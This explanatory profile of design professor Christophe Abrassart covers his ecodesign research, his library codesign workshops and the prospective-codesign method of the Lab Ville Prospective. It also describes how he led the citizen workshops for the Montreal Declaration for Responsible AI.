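# Christophe Abrassart: design, foresight and the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI

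## Who is Christophe Abrassart, and what was he trained to do?

Christophe Abrassart is a professor at the Université de Montréal's École de design, where he also co-directs the Lab Ville Prospective, a group that runs workshops on the future of cities. He was one of two scientific co-directors of the public consultation that preceded the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, a statement of principles published in 2018. He also led the consultation's workshops with citizens.

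His doctorate in management sciences was on how companies came to consider the environment when they design products. His experience running workshops helps explain his later work on AI. The Declaration's organisers wanted citizens, experts and organisations to work together on a technology whose effects nobody yet knew, and Abrassart had been running workshops on public libraries for similarly mixed groups since at least 2014.

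### Ecodesign, innovative design and foresight

Ecodesign means designing a product or service to reduce its environmental impact over its whole life cycle, from the extraction of raw materials to disposal. For about two centuries, regulators and firms had treated pollution as a local problem involving a factory, its neighbours and the river it drained into. In the early 1990s, engineers and designers began to formalise methods that followed the product across all the territories it passes through, as Abrassart and Aggeri explained in *La naissance de l'éco-conception* (2002). Franck Aggeri, a management researcher at the École des Mines de Paris, became Abrassart's regular co-author.

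The engineers' method was life-cycle analysis, which compares the environmental effects of rival products over their whole lives. The analyst first defines a "functional unit", the service that every product must deliver. For drinks packaging, it might be holding one litre, which a glass bottle, a plastic bottle or three steel cans can do. The analyst then makes an inventory of everything that goes in and out over each option's life, including energy, raw materials, carbon dioxide and waste. The analyst converts these flows into indicators, such as toxicity or contribution to the greenhouse effect, and interprets them, checking how far the result depends on the assumptions. Some results are unexpected. Glass is recyclable but heavy, and the extra emissions from transporting it can make it a worse choice than its rivals. Biofuels lower a vehicle's emissions but may increase pollution from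 farming.

Abrassart and Aggeri had doubts about using life-cycle analysis to make decisions. It calculates potential impacts rather than actual damage, and at the time it left out things that were hard to quantify, such as landscape and biodiversity. It also produces several indicators, which may favour different products. Merging them into a single score requires choosing weights, which they wrote is a political choice. They thought the method was more useful for exploring a problem and helping a group learn about it than for deciding what to do.

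Designers approached the question by looking at how people use products. Abrassart and Aggeri traced this approach to Victor Papanek, whose *Design for the Real World* (1970) attacked his profession for serving passing desires and neglecting real needs. A designer who takes this approach asks whether several households could share a washing machine, or whether people could buy clean clothes as a service, while an engineer measures the machine itself.

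Innovative design (*conception innovante*) is a French school of design theory about how groups create something when they do not know at the start what it will be. It is based at the same engineering school, renamed Mines ParisTech, which has a research chair in the subject. The theory applies to much more than the styling of objects. For example, one of the first doctoral theses listed in Mines ParisTech's *10 ans de sujets de thèse* (2019), by Nordine Benkeltoum under Armand Hatchuel, is about open-source software.

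Hatchuel and his colleague Benoit Weil gave the school its best-known model, C-K theory, where C stands for concepts and K for knowledge. Knowledge consists of propositions that a group can already judge true or false, and a concept is a proposition it cannot yet judge, such as "a library that is also a farm". The group develops the concept by adding properties to it (it lends tools, it lends seeds). Each property draws on existing knowledge or requires the group to find more, and the new knowledge suggests further properties. This differs from choosing the best item from a list, where the options exist before the work begins. Abrassart is tied to this school through a 2008 book edited by Hatchuel and Weil, to which he and Aggeri contributed a chapter on managing ecodesign.

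Foresight, or *prospective* in French, is the structured exploration of several possible futures to inform decisions now. The French tradition distinguishes it from forecasting. While a forecaster estimates how much traffic a bridge will carry in twenty years, a foresight group describes several different ways the city might look by then, some perhaps with few cars, and asks what each would mean for the decision to build. Abrassart had some contact with the practice by 2002, when he and Aggeri noted that analysts could use life-cycle methods for industrial foresight, for example to study what might happen to cars and electronics at the end of their lives. But neither of his known degrees is in foresight, and he probably learned it on the job.

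### From Paris to Montreal

The fullest outline of his career is ScholarLink's *Dr. Christophe Abrassart*, a profile on a site that compiles information about academics. According to the profile, he has a bachelor's degree in philosophy from Université Paris 1 and a doctorate in management sciences from Mines ParisTech, and spent more than ten years in research, management, audit and consulting on ecodesign, corporate social responsibility and foresight. He became an assistant professor in Montreal in late 2011 and an associate professor in June 2018. The philosophy degree and the exact dates of his posts depend on this profile, which calls for some caution because it also includes the entry requirements for a doctorate in pharmacology.

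Better sources support much of the rest. In 2002 Abrassart was already publishing from the Centre de gestion scientifique, the management research centre of the École des Mines. His thesis dates from 2011, so it came at the end of the decade of research and consulting, not before it. Its title translates as "The birth of ecodesign: actors, reasoning, management issues and horizons of an industrial rationalisation (1990–2010)". In November 2014 he was back in Paris as an examiner of *L'empreinte environnementale à l'ère de la société collaborative* (2014), a thesis that Aggeri supervised at Mines. Its subject, how to turn life-cycle analysis from an expert's tool into a collaborative one, was close to his own.

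According to ScholarLink, he co-directs the DESS, a graduate diploma, in strategic ecodesign at the École de design. He also teaches foresight to audiences outside the university. In June 2022 he spoke to Quebec local authorities at a conference of Vivre en ville, an organisation that promotes sustainable communities. In *La prospective stratégique pour imaginer les transitions socio-écologiques*, Abrassart (2022) began with the gap that the United Nations Environment Programme finds between what governments do about climate change and what they need to do. He asked which methods might narrow that gap, and how a community could arrive fairly at a way of consuming less that people would want.

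### How should a company manage ecodesign?

Much of Abrassart's early work examined why companies made little use of existing ecodesign tools. In 2002 the European Commission was promoting a standard answer, the "product-oriented environmental management system", which applied to products the quality-assurance procedures that firms already used at their factory sites. Abrassart and Aggeri called it an "empty shell" and objected that it rested on the idea of continuous improvement, without reference to what companies that had tried ecodesign did.

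Five years later, Aggeri and Abrassart (2007), in *Quels enjeux managériaux pour l'éco-conception*, proposed a "contingent model" for steering ecodesign in companies. In management theory, "contingent" means that the best way of organising depends on the firm. As an illustration, on this view a bottle maker that needs to save material and a carmaker whose product does most of its damage on the road do not need the same procedures. The proposal is consistent with the complaint of 2002, since a contingent model rules out a uniform management system.

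The catalogue entry for the 2007 paper places Abrassart at CIRAIG, a research centre on life-cycle analysis at Polytechnique Montréal. If so, he had ties to the city some years before the design school hired him, but the entry gives both men's institutions under later names, so it dates the connection only loosely. He had also written a book, *Organiser le développement durable*, with his colleagues Aggeri, Pezet and Acquier, on how pioneering companies organise sustainable development and form rules for collective action. Mathieu and Reynaud (2007) reviewed it under the same title.

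Steux and Aggeri (2019) drew on this body of work for a history of the field in *Vers une autre conceptualisation de l’éco-conception*. In the early 1990s, they wrote, the environmental expert was rather isolated, with technical knowledge but little standing with designers or managers. Companies then tried to build ecodesign into their strategy and their project teams. In practice, they often added a few environmental criteria to the specifications of an existing product, which led only to minor changes such as a recycled material or a locally made part.

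Steux and Aggeri named Abrassart's thesis among several studies of what makes ecodesign succeed, but judged that this literature had failed to explain some of the difficulties firms meet. They cited a 2017 survey by ADEME, the French environment agency, which found that 72 per cent of French companies had not yet put ecodesign into practice and only 9 per cent had ecodesigned most of their products. They recommended looking beyond the single firm to the suppliers, advisers and shared resources around it.

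### The library workshops

In Montreal, Abrassart's work shifted from companies to public institutions. In autumn 2013 the city's library service had thirteen building and renovation projects under way. It asked a research group at the École de design to help introduce codesign to these projects, with users, staff and outside specialists designing together. The service wanted ideas for particular buildings and a general guide to running codesign exercises. Abrassart and Gauthier described the first two workshops in *Le design social* (2015), written with Sébastien Proulx, from the same research group, and Marie D. Martel, who worked for the city's culture department.

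They saw two ways participation could become a sham. The organisers might hold a consultation that has no effect on the design, or seat residents beside professional designers who then dominate the discussion. People who know a place well are often unprepared to argue about it in general terms at a public meeting. The remedies they considered included preparing citizens beforehand, holding the workshop in the place itself, and encouraging the experts to think like ordinary users.

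The workshop at Pierrefonds took place on 18 April 2014, after the architecture competition for the new library, and had the narrow brief of finding ways to make the building more playful. About thirty people took part, including librarians, the winning architects, representatives of local groups and game designers. The researchers had filmed interviews with residents and made five portraits, including one of a person who read online and did not use the library. Each of five teams received a portrait and had to "take care" of its user for the day.

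One team had a keen reader on a modest income who found new titles in her own inventive ways. The facilitators prompted the team with a sketch of a game in which a librarian has lost a pink glove and an umbrella, and visitors follow clues around the building. The team instead came up with a "generator of discoveries" that starts from one book and branches out to authors, films and records, with readers' trails projected on the entrance hall wall. In the afternoon the architects presented their plans, and the teams worked out where in the building their ideas could go.

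At Villeray, on 6 June 2014, the competition had not yet taken place, and the teams considered the wider question of what the library should be for. The organisers wrote three short fictions as starting points, about a library with a garden, a café with shared workspaces and a place for exchanging amateur knowledge. They gave each fiction to two teams so that the two would disagree. The teams presented their results as the front page of a local newspaper dated 6 June 2018.

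One of the café teams proposed bringing the library's collections into a café, rather than putting a café in the library. The café would sit on top of a ground floor laid out as an indoor park. In the team's story, Jean-Luc, a student writing a thesis on wild animals in cities, strolls in from the park without noticing that he has entered a library. A librarian introduces him to a child with homework on foxes. This led the participants to a question that was not in the original brief: how much should a library display about what its visitors are working on, if it wants strangers to meet without intruding on them?

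From these two days, Abrassart and colleagues built a theory of design as a social practice that combines abduction and mediation. *Abduction* is the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's term for reasoning from a puzzling result to a hypothesis that would explain it. Designers do something similar when they start from a result they want and invent both an object and the way it would work. *Mediation* comes from the French sociologists Bruno Latour and Michel Callon, who studied how objects and controversies change the people involved in them and create new alliances. According to the theory, each process leads to more of the other in codesign. People argue over an imaginary prototype, the argument changes what they want and whom they might work with, and these changes suggest new prototypes.

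Latour and Callon mostly followed other people's projects as investigators, whereas the social designer intervenes and makes something in order to find out. The authors therefore defined social design as a "pragmatic sociology of associations", carried out through design and the social relations it sets in motion. They also insisted, citing Hatchuel, that codesign is a process of collective creation, not of decision. Abrassart had taken much the same view of life-cycle analysis thirteen years earlier.

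The workshops produced ideas, and the authors reported that the Villeray day supplied criteria for the competition's vision statement. There is less evidence for the theory's claim that codesign creates new social arrangements. Architects, librarians and game designers worked together when they otherwise might not have, but the communities of readers and the mixing of rich and poor neighbours existed only in the prototypes, and the authors had no later observations from a finished building. Abrassart and Proulx had also prepared and led both days, and Martel's employer had commissioned the work. The city was satisfied enough to continue. Ville de Montréal's *Journée de co-design de la bibliothèque de Pointe-Saint-Charles* records that the pair ran another library workshop that September.

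The limited role of ordinary residents is a weaker point, given how much the authors worried about sham participation. At Pierrefonds, the people in the films could at least come and debate with the teams in the afternoon. At Villeray, the roughly thirty guests were librarians, borough managers, elected officials, representatives of local organisations and experts. Residents' views were presented through interview extracts and photographs, and each team built its afternoon's work around a fictional user.

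## How does prospective codesign work?

Prospective codesign is the workshop method of the Lab Ville Prospective in the Université de Montréal's Faculty of Planning. A mixed group receives a scenario set ten or twenty years ahead, turns it into a story about somebody's day, and then works backwards to actions people could start now.

It is unclear when the lab began, but its team was active by May 2015, when Abrassart and two colleagues gave a talk about a workshop that imagined Lachine, a Montreal borough, as a "city of the circular economy" in 2040. One colleague, Franck Scherrer, is probably the lab's other director. *Le parc Jean-Drapeau en 2037* (Abrassart, Scherrer and colleagues, 2018) lists him first in the lab's team and gives his title as professor and director of the university's school of urban planning and landscape architecture. By January 2026 he was a full professor there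 and academic director of Chemins de transition, a university initiative on the ecological transition, according to the programme in Kollectif's *Futurs en chantier* (2026). The other colleague, Nicolas Lavoie, had been a planner for the city since 2001 and was also a doctoral student.

The lab works mainly for the city of Montreal, its boroughs and city-controlled bodies. In 2016 the lab ran a project on the circular economy, in which participants imagined back lanes in Rosemont and a new district around the university's future Outremont campus. Montréal en commun's *Cahier de projets* lists the lab among the partners of the city's innovation programme. In his 2022 talk to local authorities, Abrassart also counted the Montreal Declaration's workshops among the lab's projects.

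### A detour through the future

Prospective codesign combines design, participation and foresight. It uses scenarios and prototypes of things that do not yet exist to give people something unfamiliar to discuss, and it brings citizens, organisations and experts together for the discussion. The group imagines a future at a distant date, then reasons back to the steps that would bring it about or prevent it, a technique known as backcasting.

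In September 2018, Abrassart explained the purpose of the detour to commissioners of the Office de consultation publique de Montréal (OCPM), the city's public consultation office. According to the transcript, OCPM's *Séance de la soirée du 27 septembre 2018* (2018), he said the lab did foresight to see which good ideas it could bring back to enrich the plans managers were already making, not for the pleasure of escaping into the imagination.

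The detour is meant to overcome cognitive fixation, the tendency to keep to familiar solutions. People who plan a park, for example, start from the one they have, with its present tenants and budget, and tend to propose more of the same. The lab therefore begins with defixation exercises. In *Fabriquer la ville de demain par le projet exploratoire*, Lavoie, Abrassart and Scherrer (2019) showed an audience of planners several puzzles, including one where the task is to join a set of dots with four straight lines without lifting the pencil. In the classic version, with nine dots in a square, this works only if the lines run past the edge of the square, which most people assume is not allowed. The next task is to use three lines, which requires giving up another assumption, that a line has to pass through the centre of each dot.

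The same presentation applied this thinking to city services. A "trottibus" is a bus without a vehicle, in which children walk to school together along a fixed route with adults. Someone who thinks of a bus as a machine will try to improve the engine or the timetable, and is unlikely to think of this. In the lab's vocabulary, the trottibus revises the identity of the object.

The theory behind prospective codesign comes from the innovative design school at Mines. In 2006, Pascal Le Masson, Hatchuel and Weil distinguished between rule-based and innovative design. In rule-based design, established professions organise a project and converge on objectives set in advance. In innovative design, the group first explores what the objectives might be. Lavoie and colleagues argued that urban planners have tools for rule-based design but increasingly face problems that call for innovative design. Abrassart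 keeps ordinary project management, with its controls on quality, cost and deadlines, but adds a period of "structured divergence" before it to give managers more options.

The lab took from Georges Amar, a French foresight specialist who has written about transport, the idea that people prefer something familiar that does not work to something promising that they do not know. Amar thinks foresight should provide words and concepts for the unknown, so that people can think about it and act on it while it remains unknown. This is why the lab's workshops end in stories, each with a title and a main character, and why its cards and scenarios have odd names.

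### Four types of hypothesis

The lab develops scenarios using morphological analysis, a method it took from the French foresight scholar Michel Godet. The analyst draws up a table with a row for each variable that might affect the future, such as the economy or technology, and fills each row with several hypotheses about how that variable could develop. A scenario combines one hypothesis from each row, so four variables with four hypotheses each give 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible scenarios.

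The quality of the scenarios depends on the hypotheses in the boxes. In conventional practice, these come from observed trends or from experts. Abrassart sorts hypotheses into four types, two of which go beyond those sources. In his 2022 talk, he illustrated the four types with the variable "low-carbon mobility in Quebec in 2030".

| Type of hypothesis | Abrassart's label | His example |
|---|---|---|
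| Enriched dominant design | Known-known | Dense districts around public transport stations, improved by services that combine several means of transport |
| Expert opinion | Known-unknown | The share of electric cars in Quebec in 2030; the power and environmental footprint of their batteries |
| Weak signal | Unknown-known | Not travelling at all, thanks to remote work and a reorganisation of daily schedules, as in the "15-minute city" |
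| Unknown concept | Unknown-unknown | The "electric bicycle of the seven places", with a 28-kilometre reach |

The dominant design is the solution that planners already favour, with some additions. Expert opinion makes sense when everybody understands the question but nobody has the figure, so specialists are asked to estimate it. A weak signal is something that already exists on a small scale but whose importance people have not yet grasped.

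The bicycle is harder to classify. Its French name, *vélo électrique des 7 lieux*, appears to be a pun on the seven-league boots of fairy tales, since seven leagues of four kilometres make 28. Abrassart imagined a network of fast cycle paths with stations that would also be centres of local life, so that people could travel far on a light vehicle and feel safe. Electric bicycles and fast cycle paths already existed when he drew up the typology in 2021, but he combined them and proposed using a bicycle for journeys that most people would make by car. Another analyst might put the bicycle in a different row, because the line between a weak signal and an unknown concept is a matter of judgement. The typology is still useful as a check, because a group that finds only dominant designs and expert estimates in its table can expect scenarios that resemble its existing plans.

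### The Parc Jean-Drapeau in 2037

Parc Jean-Drapeau occupies two islands in the St Lawrence River, the site of the 1967 world's fair, Expo 67. It includes a motor-racing circuit, a casino and an amusement park. In 2017 the Société du parc Jean-Drapeau, the park's municipal operator, was preparing a master plan for 2018–2028 and asked the lab to add some foresight. The Société's earlier studies had proposed building on the legacy of Expo 67 and the geography of the islands. The lab deliberately set both aside, along with the usual idea of a city park as a quiet green space with a catalogue of activities.

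The workshop took place on 17 October 2017, the second day of a conference on low-carbon urban transport that brought together researchers and professionals from Quebec and France. Participants toured the park in the morning and heard how Lyon and other cities handled access to large parks. They then split into four teams, with the park's representatives spread among them.

The lab had turned its morphological table into a card game. There were six variables with six hypotheses each, so the deck had 36 cards in six families:

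- existing uses of the park, enriched (such as "the casino for all")
- unknown uses (such as a 24-hour adventure park)
- low-carbon ways of getting there
- "orientation mechanisms", or ways of moving around that are an experience in themselves
- places in the park, which the lab described as neutrally as it could
- types of user

Each team drew one card at random from each family, which allows 6⁶ = 46,656 different hands. It could also write a card of its own. The team had about 90 minutes to find some logic in the hand, give the scenario a title and tell the story of a user's day in 2037, which was to seem extraordinary in 2017 but ordinary in 2037. Finally, the team named two actions that could start straight away and two partners who could help. No card appeared in more than one hand, so the teams evidently shared a single deck, and 12 of the 36 cards went unused.

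One team drew these cards: the museum in a park, the "work-out in nature" (working outdoors while on the move), the "hub of the physical internet", the surprise shuttle, the big car park and the nomadic remote worker. In the physical internet idea, visitors would carry objects or energy and pass them on to other visitors for the return trip, so that one journey moves both people and goods. Passengers would board the surprise shuttle without knowing its destination.

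Some of the cards fitted together at once. The remote worker could do the work-out in nature, and somebody had already wished for "ephemeral surprises" in the icebreaker, which suited the shuttle. The physical internet was harder to fit in. The team first thought of natural stones that visitors would pick up on arrival, use in an art workshop and leave behind for the next person. By the second round of discussion, the team had decided that people would exchange ideas instead, and it built the scenario around them.

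In the team's scenario, "Come and bounce back in the Garden of Ideas", a remote worker stuck on a difficult project comes to the park for inspiration. She arrives in a glass bubble by water, land or air, and does not know in advance which it will be. She pedals to move the bubble around the park, and it stops at places where she can use her phone to collect ideas that other visitors have left in a virtual museum. The bubble's colour shows whether she would like company. Four times a year, the park holds a harvest of ideas and archives them in the Biosphère, the dome that housed the American pavilion at Expo 67.

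Working back to the present, it proposed partnering with the carmaker Tesla to study self-driving bubbles, and with the video game company Ubisoft to make a three-dimensional model of the park for the virtual museum.

The story shows how a random hand of cards can lead people away from their habits, but also how a card's original purpose can get lost. The physical internet card was about reducing the environmental impact of transport, and by the end it had become a way to share ideas among people riding in custom-built vehicles. The scenario still addressed a practical problem. Abrassart told the OCPM commissioners that little happens in the park on weekdays, and that people who can work anywhere might use it then.

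One of the other teams proposed turning retired metro cars into places to work, cook and meet, with the city's transit company as a partner. That project is easier to picture starting in 2018. Another team rejected its card showing a family of eco-friendly, connected campers, because most members thought it would help to privatise public space.

### Why draw the cards at random?

In classical foresight, the analyst chooses hypotheses that go together, such as an ageing population, more health services and less commuting. Abrassart and colleagues objected that scenarios built this way hold no surprises, so they are poor at starting a discussion. A trigger scenario has to make people think of something they otherwise would not, even if the scenario is unlikely. One way to do this is to combine cards that do not obviously match. The lab borrowed the idea from the exquisite corpse, a surrealist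 game in which each player adds to a sentence or drawing without seeing what the others have done.

The random draw departed from common practice and from the lab's own source, Godet's table, which helps an analyst cover the possible futures systematically. The four teams in the park tried four of 46,656 possible combinations, so their scenarios cannot count as a survey of what might happen to the park.

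The lab recorded several drawbacks. The random draw led to very exploratory scenarios and disoriented some participants. It also gave less room to variables discussed by the steering committee, which was mostly park staff, and the park company did not take ownership of the process as much as the lab had hoped. The foreign experts brought surprising references, but also proposals that were *hors-sol* ("off the ground"), with little relation to the park's development issues. Outsiders working from random cards can more easily ignore a client's assumptions, but this also makes them likely to produce ideas the client cannot use.

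The lab also reported that all the participants were interested and satisfied, though it partly attributed this to the novelty of the format. Satisfaction is weak evidence that the method overcomes fixation. A better test would give some teams random hands and others coherent ones, and ask independent judges to compare the results.

The lab proposed a second phase that would keep the cards but add hypotheses closer to the company's concerns. It would consist of three short workshops between April and June 2018, on play, on coworking and leisure, and on the circular economy and urban agriculture. In September, Lavoie told the commissioners that the project "was to have" a second phase, which suggests that it had not happened.

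Montreal elected a new administration in November 2017, less than three weeks after the workshop, and the park company's board also changed. The new mayor asked the OCPM to consult the public on a vision for the park. Abrassart and Lavoie presented their scenarios at one of its hearings, where a commissioner asked how they would preserve the memory of the place and its historic buildings. Abrassart replied with a story that is not among the four scenarios in the lab's report. In it, a Japanese couple arrives by canoe and spends a week going from camp to camp, learning Indigenous knowledge and finding their way by the stars. He added that such routes could also include exhibitions and heritage.

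The public wanted something different, and OCPM's *Plan directeur d'aménagement et de développement du parc Jean-Drapeau* (2019) concluded that the park needed a major shift back towards protecting its natural and built heritage. The lab had tried to free its participants' thinking from these features. The Société du parc Jean-Drapeau based its new master plan, published in 2021, on values and directions drawn from the consultation.

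The lab's presentation was one of about fifty that the commission heard, and any influence would be hard to isolate because other people had similar ideas. For example, one team had used its blank card to add Foresta Lumina, a night-time light trail by the Quebec company Moment Factory, and Moment Factory proposed a night trail for the park during the consultation. Other participants asked for urban agriculture and an open-air museum, both of which were in the lab's deck.

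### Living within 250 metres of home

Four months before the park workshop, the lab ran one with a clearer follow-up. This workshop, known as P37, took place on 9 June 2017 for a client, the Montreal borough of Rosemont–La Petite-Patrie. About sixty people came, according to the borough's report, *L'atelier de codesign prospectif P37* (2017). They included residents, students, borough employees and people from fields such as housing, food, culture and education.

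The premise was "live, work and have fun within 250 metres of home in 2037". Most neighbourhoods do not have an office, a clinic and a cinema all within that distance, so participants had to rethink what these places were, for instance by letting one building serve several purposes.

They worked from four scenarios that the lab had prepared, instead of drawing cards. The scenarios imagined neighbourhoods organised around the circular economy and mutual help, local centres of collaborative business, a network of paths for a life on the move, and "e-care zones with robot companions", where digital technology would help to look after people near their homes. In the later exercises, the groups placed the scenarios in the actual borough, then used backcasting to work out what they wanted and how to get there.

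Lavoie and colleagues listed the results two years later. Participants wanted to live in one neighbourhood but belong to several, and to count on their neighbours at any time. They suggested a "Socio Pass" to recognise people's contributions to local life, and green corridors linking streets and parks to institutions such as hospitals, as a form of preventive care. Lavoie and colleagues also listed an ethical debate on "digital controls", but not the positions people took. The Socio Pass could easily have prompted such a debate, since it would have to record who contributed in order to reward them.

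The borough's first summary of the day was more general. It stressed a mix of people, transport that encourages everybody to use public places, fewer barriers between different uses of a space, and the need to avoid gentrification and inequality. The mayor, François William Croteau, also announced that he would set up neighbourhood committees of residents, which the borough would consult early about every investment project in their area, and a participatory budget of up to $250,000 from 2018.

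The programme began in February 2019, a year late. In *Le programme Projets participatifs citoyens est lancé!* (2019), the borough of Rosemont–La Petite-Patrie traced the programme's origin to the P37 workshop. The rules kept the workshop's slogan but doubled the radius, defining a neighbourhood as an area less than 500 metres from home where one can "live, work and have fun". Each group of residents could receive up to $10,000 for its own projects, with help from the Centre d'écologie urbaine de Montréal, a non-profit.

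This was smaller than what the mayor had described. Five groups took part in the first year and could receive at most $50,000 between them. Designing their own small projects also gave residents a narrower role than advising on all local investment. The results were modest and useful. The groups planted greenery in parks, put on exhibitions, painted markings in back lanes and built a terrace beside a school, according to the Arrondissement de Rosemont–La Petite-Patrie's *Projets participatifs citoyens dans Rosemont-La Petite-Patrie* (2019). The second call drew responses from 450 residents, 150 more than the year before, according to the borough's *450 citoyens prêts à se mobiliser pour améliorer leur milieu de vie* (2020). The third edition had about fifty projects in eleven neighbourhoods, according to *3e édition des projets participatifs citoyens*, published by the mayor's party, Projet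 Montréal.

It is unclear how much of this the borough owed to prospective codesign. Croteau announced the committees within days of the workshop, before the lab had delivered its full report, so he may have had the idea already. At the launch he described the programme as a logical continuation of the borough's earlier green lanes and citizen-made public spaces. The first groups' projects did not involve robot companions or digital controls. P37 did give him an occasion, a slogan and sixty people who had spent a day thinking about their neighbourhoods.

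## What did he do in the making of the Montreal Declaration?

Eight months after the P37 workshop, Abrassart began applying the same kind of exercise to artificial intelligence. The Montreal Declaration is a set of ethical principles for people who develop AI, use it or make rules for it. The Université de Montréal began the project on 3 November 2017, at the close of an international forum, with a short draft based on seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. The final version has ten principles and came out on 4 December 2018, according to Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)*. In between, the organisers held a public consultation, which they called co-construction. Citizens, experts and organisations met in workshops, and others answered an online questionnaire or sent in written submissions.

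### His part in the project

Abrassart and Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a philosopher at the university, were the project's scientific co-directors. Dilhac led the committee that drafted the principles and Abrassart led the citizen deliberation, according to Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*. They shared responsibility for the analysis and recommendations with Pascale Lehoux, a professor of public health who holds a chair on responsible innovation. Lise Gauvin, the dean of the School of Public Health, was in charge of evaluating the process and its impact.

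The project was Dilhac's idea. Abrassart was not on the committee that planned the forum, or among the nine people, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who wrote the first draft. He did help with the final text. The credits in Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable's *Rapport de la Déclaration de Montréal* (2018) list him in a drafting team of eighteen, but they don't show who wrote which principle.

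There is no known account of how he joined, but he and Dilhac both belonged to the Centre de recherche en éthique, an ethics research centre, and may have met there. Two colleagues from his earlier projects were also involved. Marie D. Martel, his co-author on the library workshops, had become a professor of library science and joined the drafting team. Franck Scherrer of the Lab Ville Prospective was one of the experts the organisers consulted.

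### Why ask citizens?

The co-directors, Dilhac and Abrassart (2018), explained their approach in *Démarche et méthodologie*, a part of the final report that they wrote together. They answered the common objections that the public is too ignorant to discuss technical questions and that demagogues can exploit its prejudices. They thought that groups could overcome these problems if they were diverse and had reliable information, if the discussion was moderated, and if the organisers repeated the exercise with many groups.

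The last condition comes from a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If each member of a group judges independently and has a better than even chance of being right, a majority vote is more reliable than one person's judgement, and it becomes more reliable as the group grows. For example, if each person has a 60 per cent chance of being right, a majority vote among three people is right about 65 per cent of the time, and among 101 people about 98 per cent. But if each person has only a 40 per cent chance, a majority vote among three is right about 35 per cent of the time, which is worse than one person's judgement.

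Dilhac and Abrassart argued that a well-run discussion makes each participant more competent, which helps satisfy the first assumption. But discussion also violates the second, because people who talk to each other no longer judge independently. To compensate, they proposed holding many small discussions instead of one large one.

This only partly works, because every table heard a similar introduction and received the same list of principles, so different groups could easily make the same mistake. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, but Dilhac and Abrassart themselves wrote that many ethical questions about AI require a choice between legitimate values, such as a patient's health and the patient's consent to the use of their data. Their simpler argument, that everyone should have a say in AI because it affects everyone, is more convincing. On this view, experts should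 inform citizens, and ethicists should clarify the issues and point out bad arguments, but neither should decide for the citizens.

### How a workshop ran

The workshops in public libraries, called citizen cafés, lasted three hours. They began with half an hour on AI, its ethical issues and the scenarios. Participants then split into three or four tables, each with a facilitator and a theme such as health or education. The groups had five to eight people according to Université de Montréal, and six to ten according to Dilhac and Abrassart.

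Each table read a short story set in Quebec in 2025 and spent about an hour discussing the ethical issues it raised. The participants then worked backwards to what Quebec should do in 2018–2020, and wrote a 2020 newspaper front page announcing one important measure. The day ended with a general discussion. Everybody had a booklet with the draft principles, a glossary and examples of possible measures, such as a law, a label or a research programme.

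The organisers based the format on the "world café", in which people move from table to table and build on the previous group's ideas. But they kept each participant at the same table so that the discussions could go deeper. They also held longer workshops at the Société des arts technologiques (SAT) in Montreal and the Musée de la civilisation in Quebec City. These included more experts and organisations. Participants discussed ethical issues in the morning and recommendations in the afternoon.

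A team of nine, including the co-directors and doctoral students in criminology, robotics, bioethics and communication, wrote the scenarios. Each story combined a problem in one sector, a person's experience in 2025, a type of AI and some ethical issues. In one, a man called Olivier learns from his phone that one of his 126 "digital twins", people with similar health profiles, has depression. The health service's algorithm advises him to get preventive treatment and work less, but he ignores the advice because he has an important contract. Over the next few months, 25 of his twins receive the same diagnosis. The AI technique in this story is clustering, which sorts people into groups with similar characteristics, and one of the issues is the confidentiality of health data.

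The Declaration workshops took their mixed groups, the story about somebody's life and the detour through the future from the Lab Ville Prospective's urban workshops. Teams had already written newspaper front pages at Villeray. Participants received finished scenarios, as at P37.

The main changes made the exercise more practical. The organisers set the stories seven years ahead instead of twenty because they expected AI to spread rapidly during the 2020s. Most stories described a dilemma or dispute rather than an appealing way to live. Participants at the tables also had to propose measures for the whole of Quebec, rather than ideas for one client's park or neighbourhood.

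The list of principles was another change. People who receive seven values at the start will probably sort their concerns under those headings and may overlook any that don't fit. The organisers allowed for this by including "orphan issues", their term for issues that no principle covered. Participants at a table could propose an addition to the Declaration if they found one.

### Sharing the street with self-driving cars

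For example, participants at one library table discussed a scenario in which two Montreal boroughs have given priority to self-driving electric cars. One of the boroughs is Rosemont–La Petite-Patrie, the lab's client for P37. The cars usually travel at 25 kilometres an hour, but at rush hour they can reach 50 on a few main roads, where barriers keep pedestrians out. They run in "altruistic" mode, which protects the greatest number of people, even if that puts the passenger at risk.

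Cyclists are angry that the barriers have taken over public space. They protest by throwing themselves in front of the cars, knowing that the altruistic setting will protect them. But Robin, a computer specialist, has secretly changed the setting on his wife Samia's car so that it protects her first. The car badly injures a protester who crosses the barrier and jumps in front of it.

Eight citizens discussed the story. They were interested in new technology, and they also cycled and walked with their families. They began by writing questions on sticky notes. Who is responsible for the accident? Could somebody trace all of a person's journeys? Would poorer districts get the same roads as richer ones? After about 45 minutes they voted with coloured stickers and settled on three issues for 2025:

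- Hackers could attack the central system that keeps the traffic moving.
- The cars' settings could favour some social classes, for example with "VIP" settings.
- People could lose their freedom to travel spontaneously and without being tracked.

Security was not among the draft's seven values, so the table added it.

The participants then made six proposals for 2018–2020, including training in "collective vigilance", modelled on the driving licence, and a committee representing different interests, with the power to make decisions about accidents and injustices. They also wanted the city to evaluate its urban plan during the transition to self-driving cars.

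Their front page, dated 13 March 2020, announced that Quebec's public libraries had started a course on self-driving transport. The course would cover how to share the street, how the cars' algorithms should be set, and how to get involved in the city's decision-making committee.

Dilhac and Abrassart liked this result because the participants at the table had looked beyond the question of whom a car should hit. They contrasted it with the Moral Machine, an MIT website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. They saw that approach as an example of "paradigm bias", where one way of posing a problem hides the others. This is close to the cognitive fixation that the lab had tried to reduce in its urban workshops.

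But the organisers had also framed the problem. They gave a story about barriers and angry cyclists to a group of people who cycled, and unsurprisingly the group cared about access to the street. People who cannot drive because of a disability might have seen the cars as a source of freedom. The idea of teaching the course in libraries came from a group meeting in a library, and the organisers already expected libraries to play a key role in the responsible use of AI. The proposals may still be good, but they are weak evidence of what Montrealers in general would want.

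At a full-day workshop, nearly ten researchers and other specialists, joined by one citizen from an earlier library café, discussed a delivery company that might have to cut 1,000 of its 3,000 jobs because of AI. Their more ambitious front page announced a permanent committee of several ministries, $10 billion over five years for digital literacy, and a $2 billion insurance fund, financed by AI's productivity gains, to help people retrain and adapt. This table had more time and expertise, and its members knew the government programmes they wanted to change.

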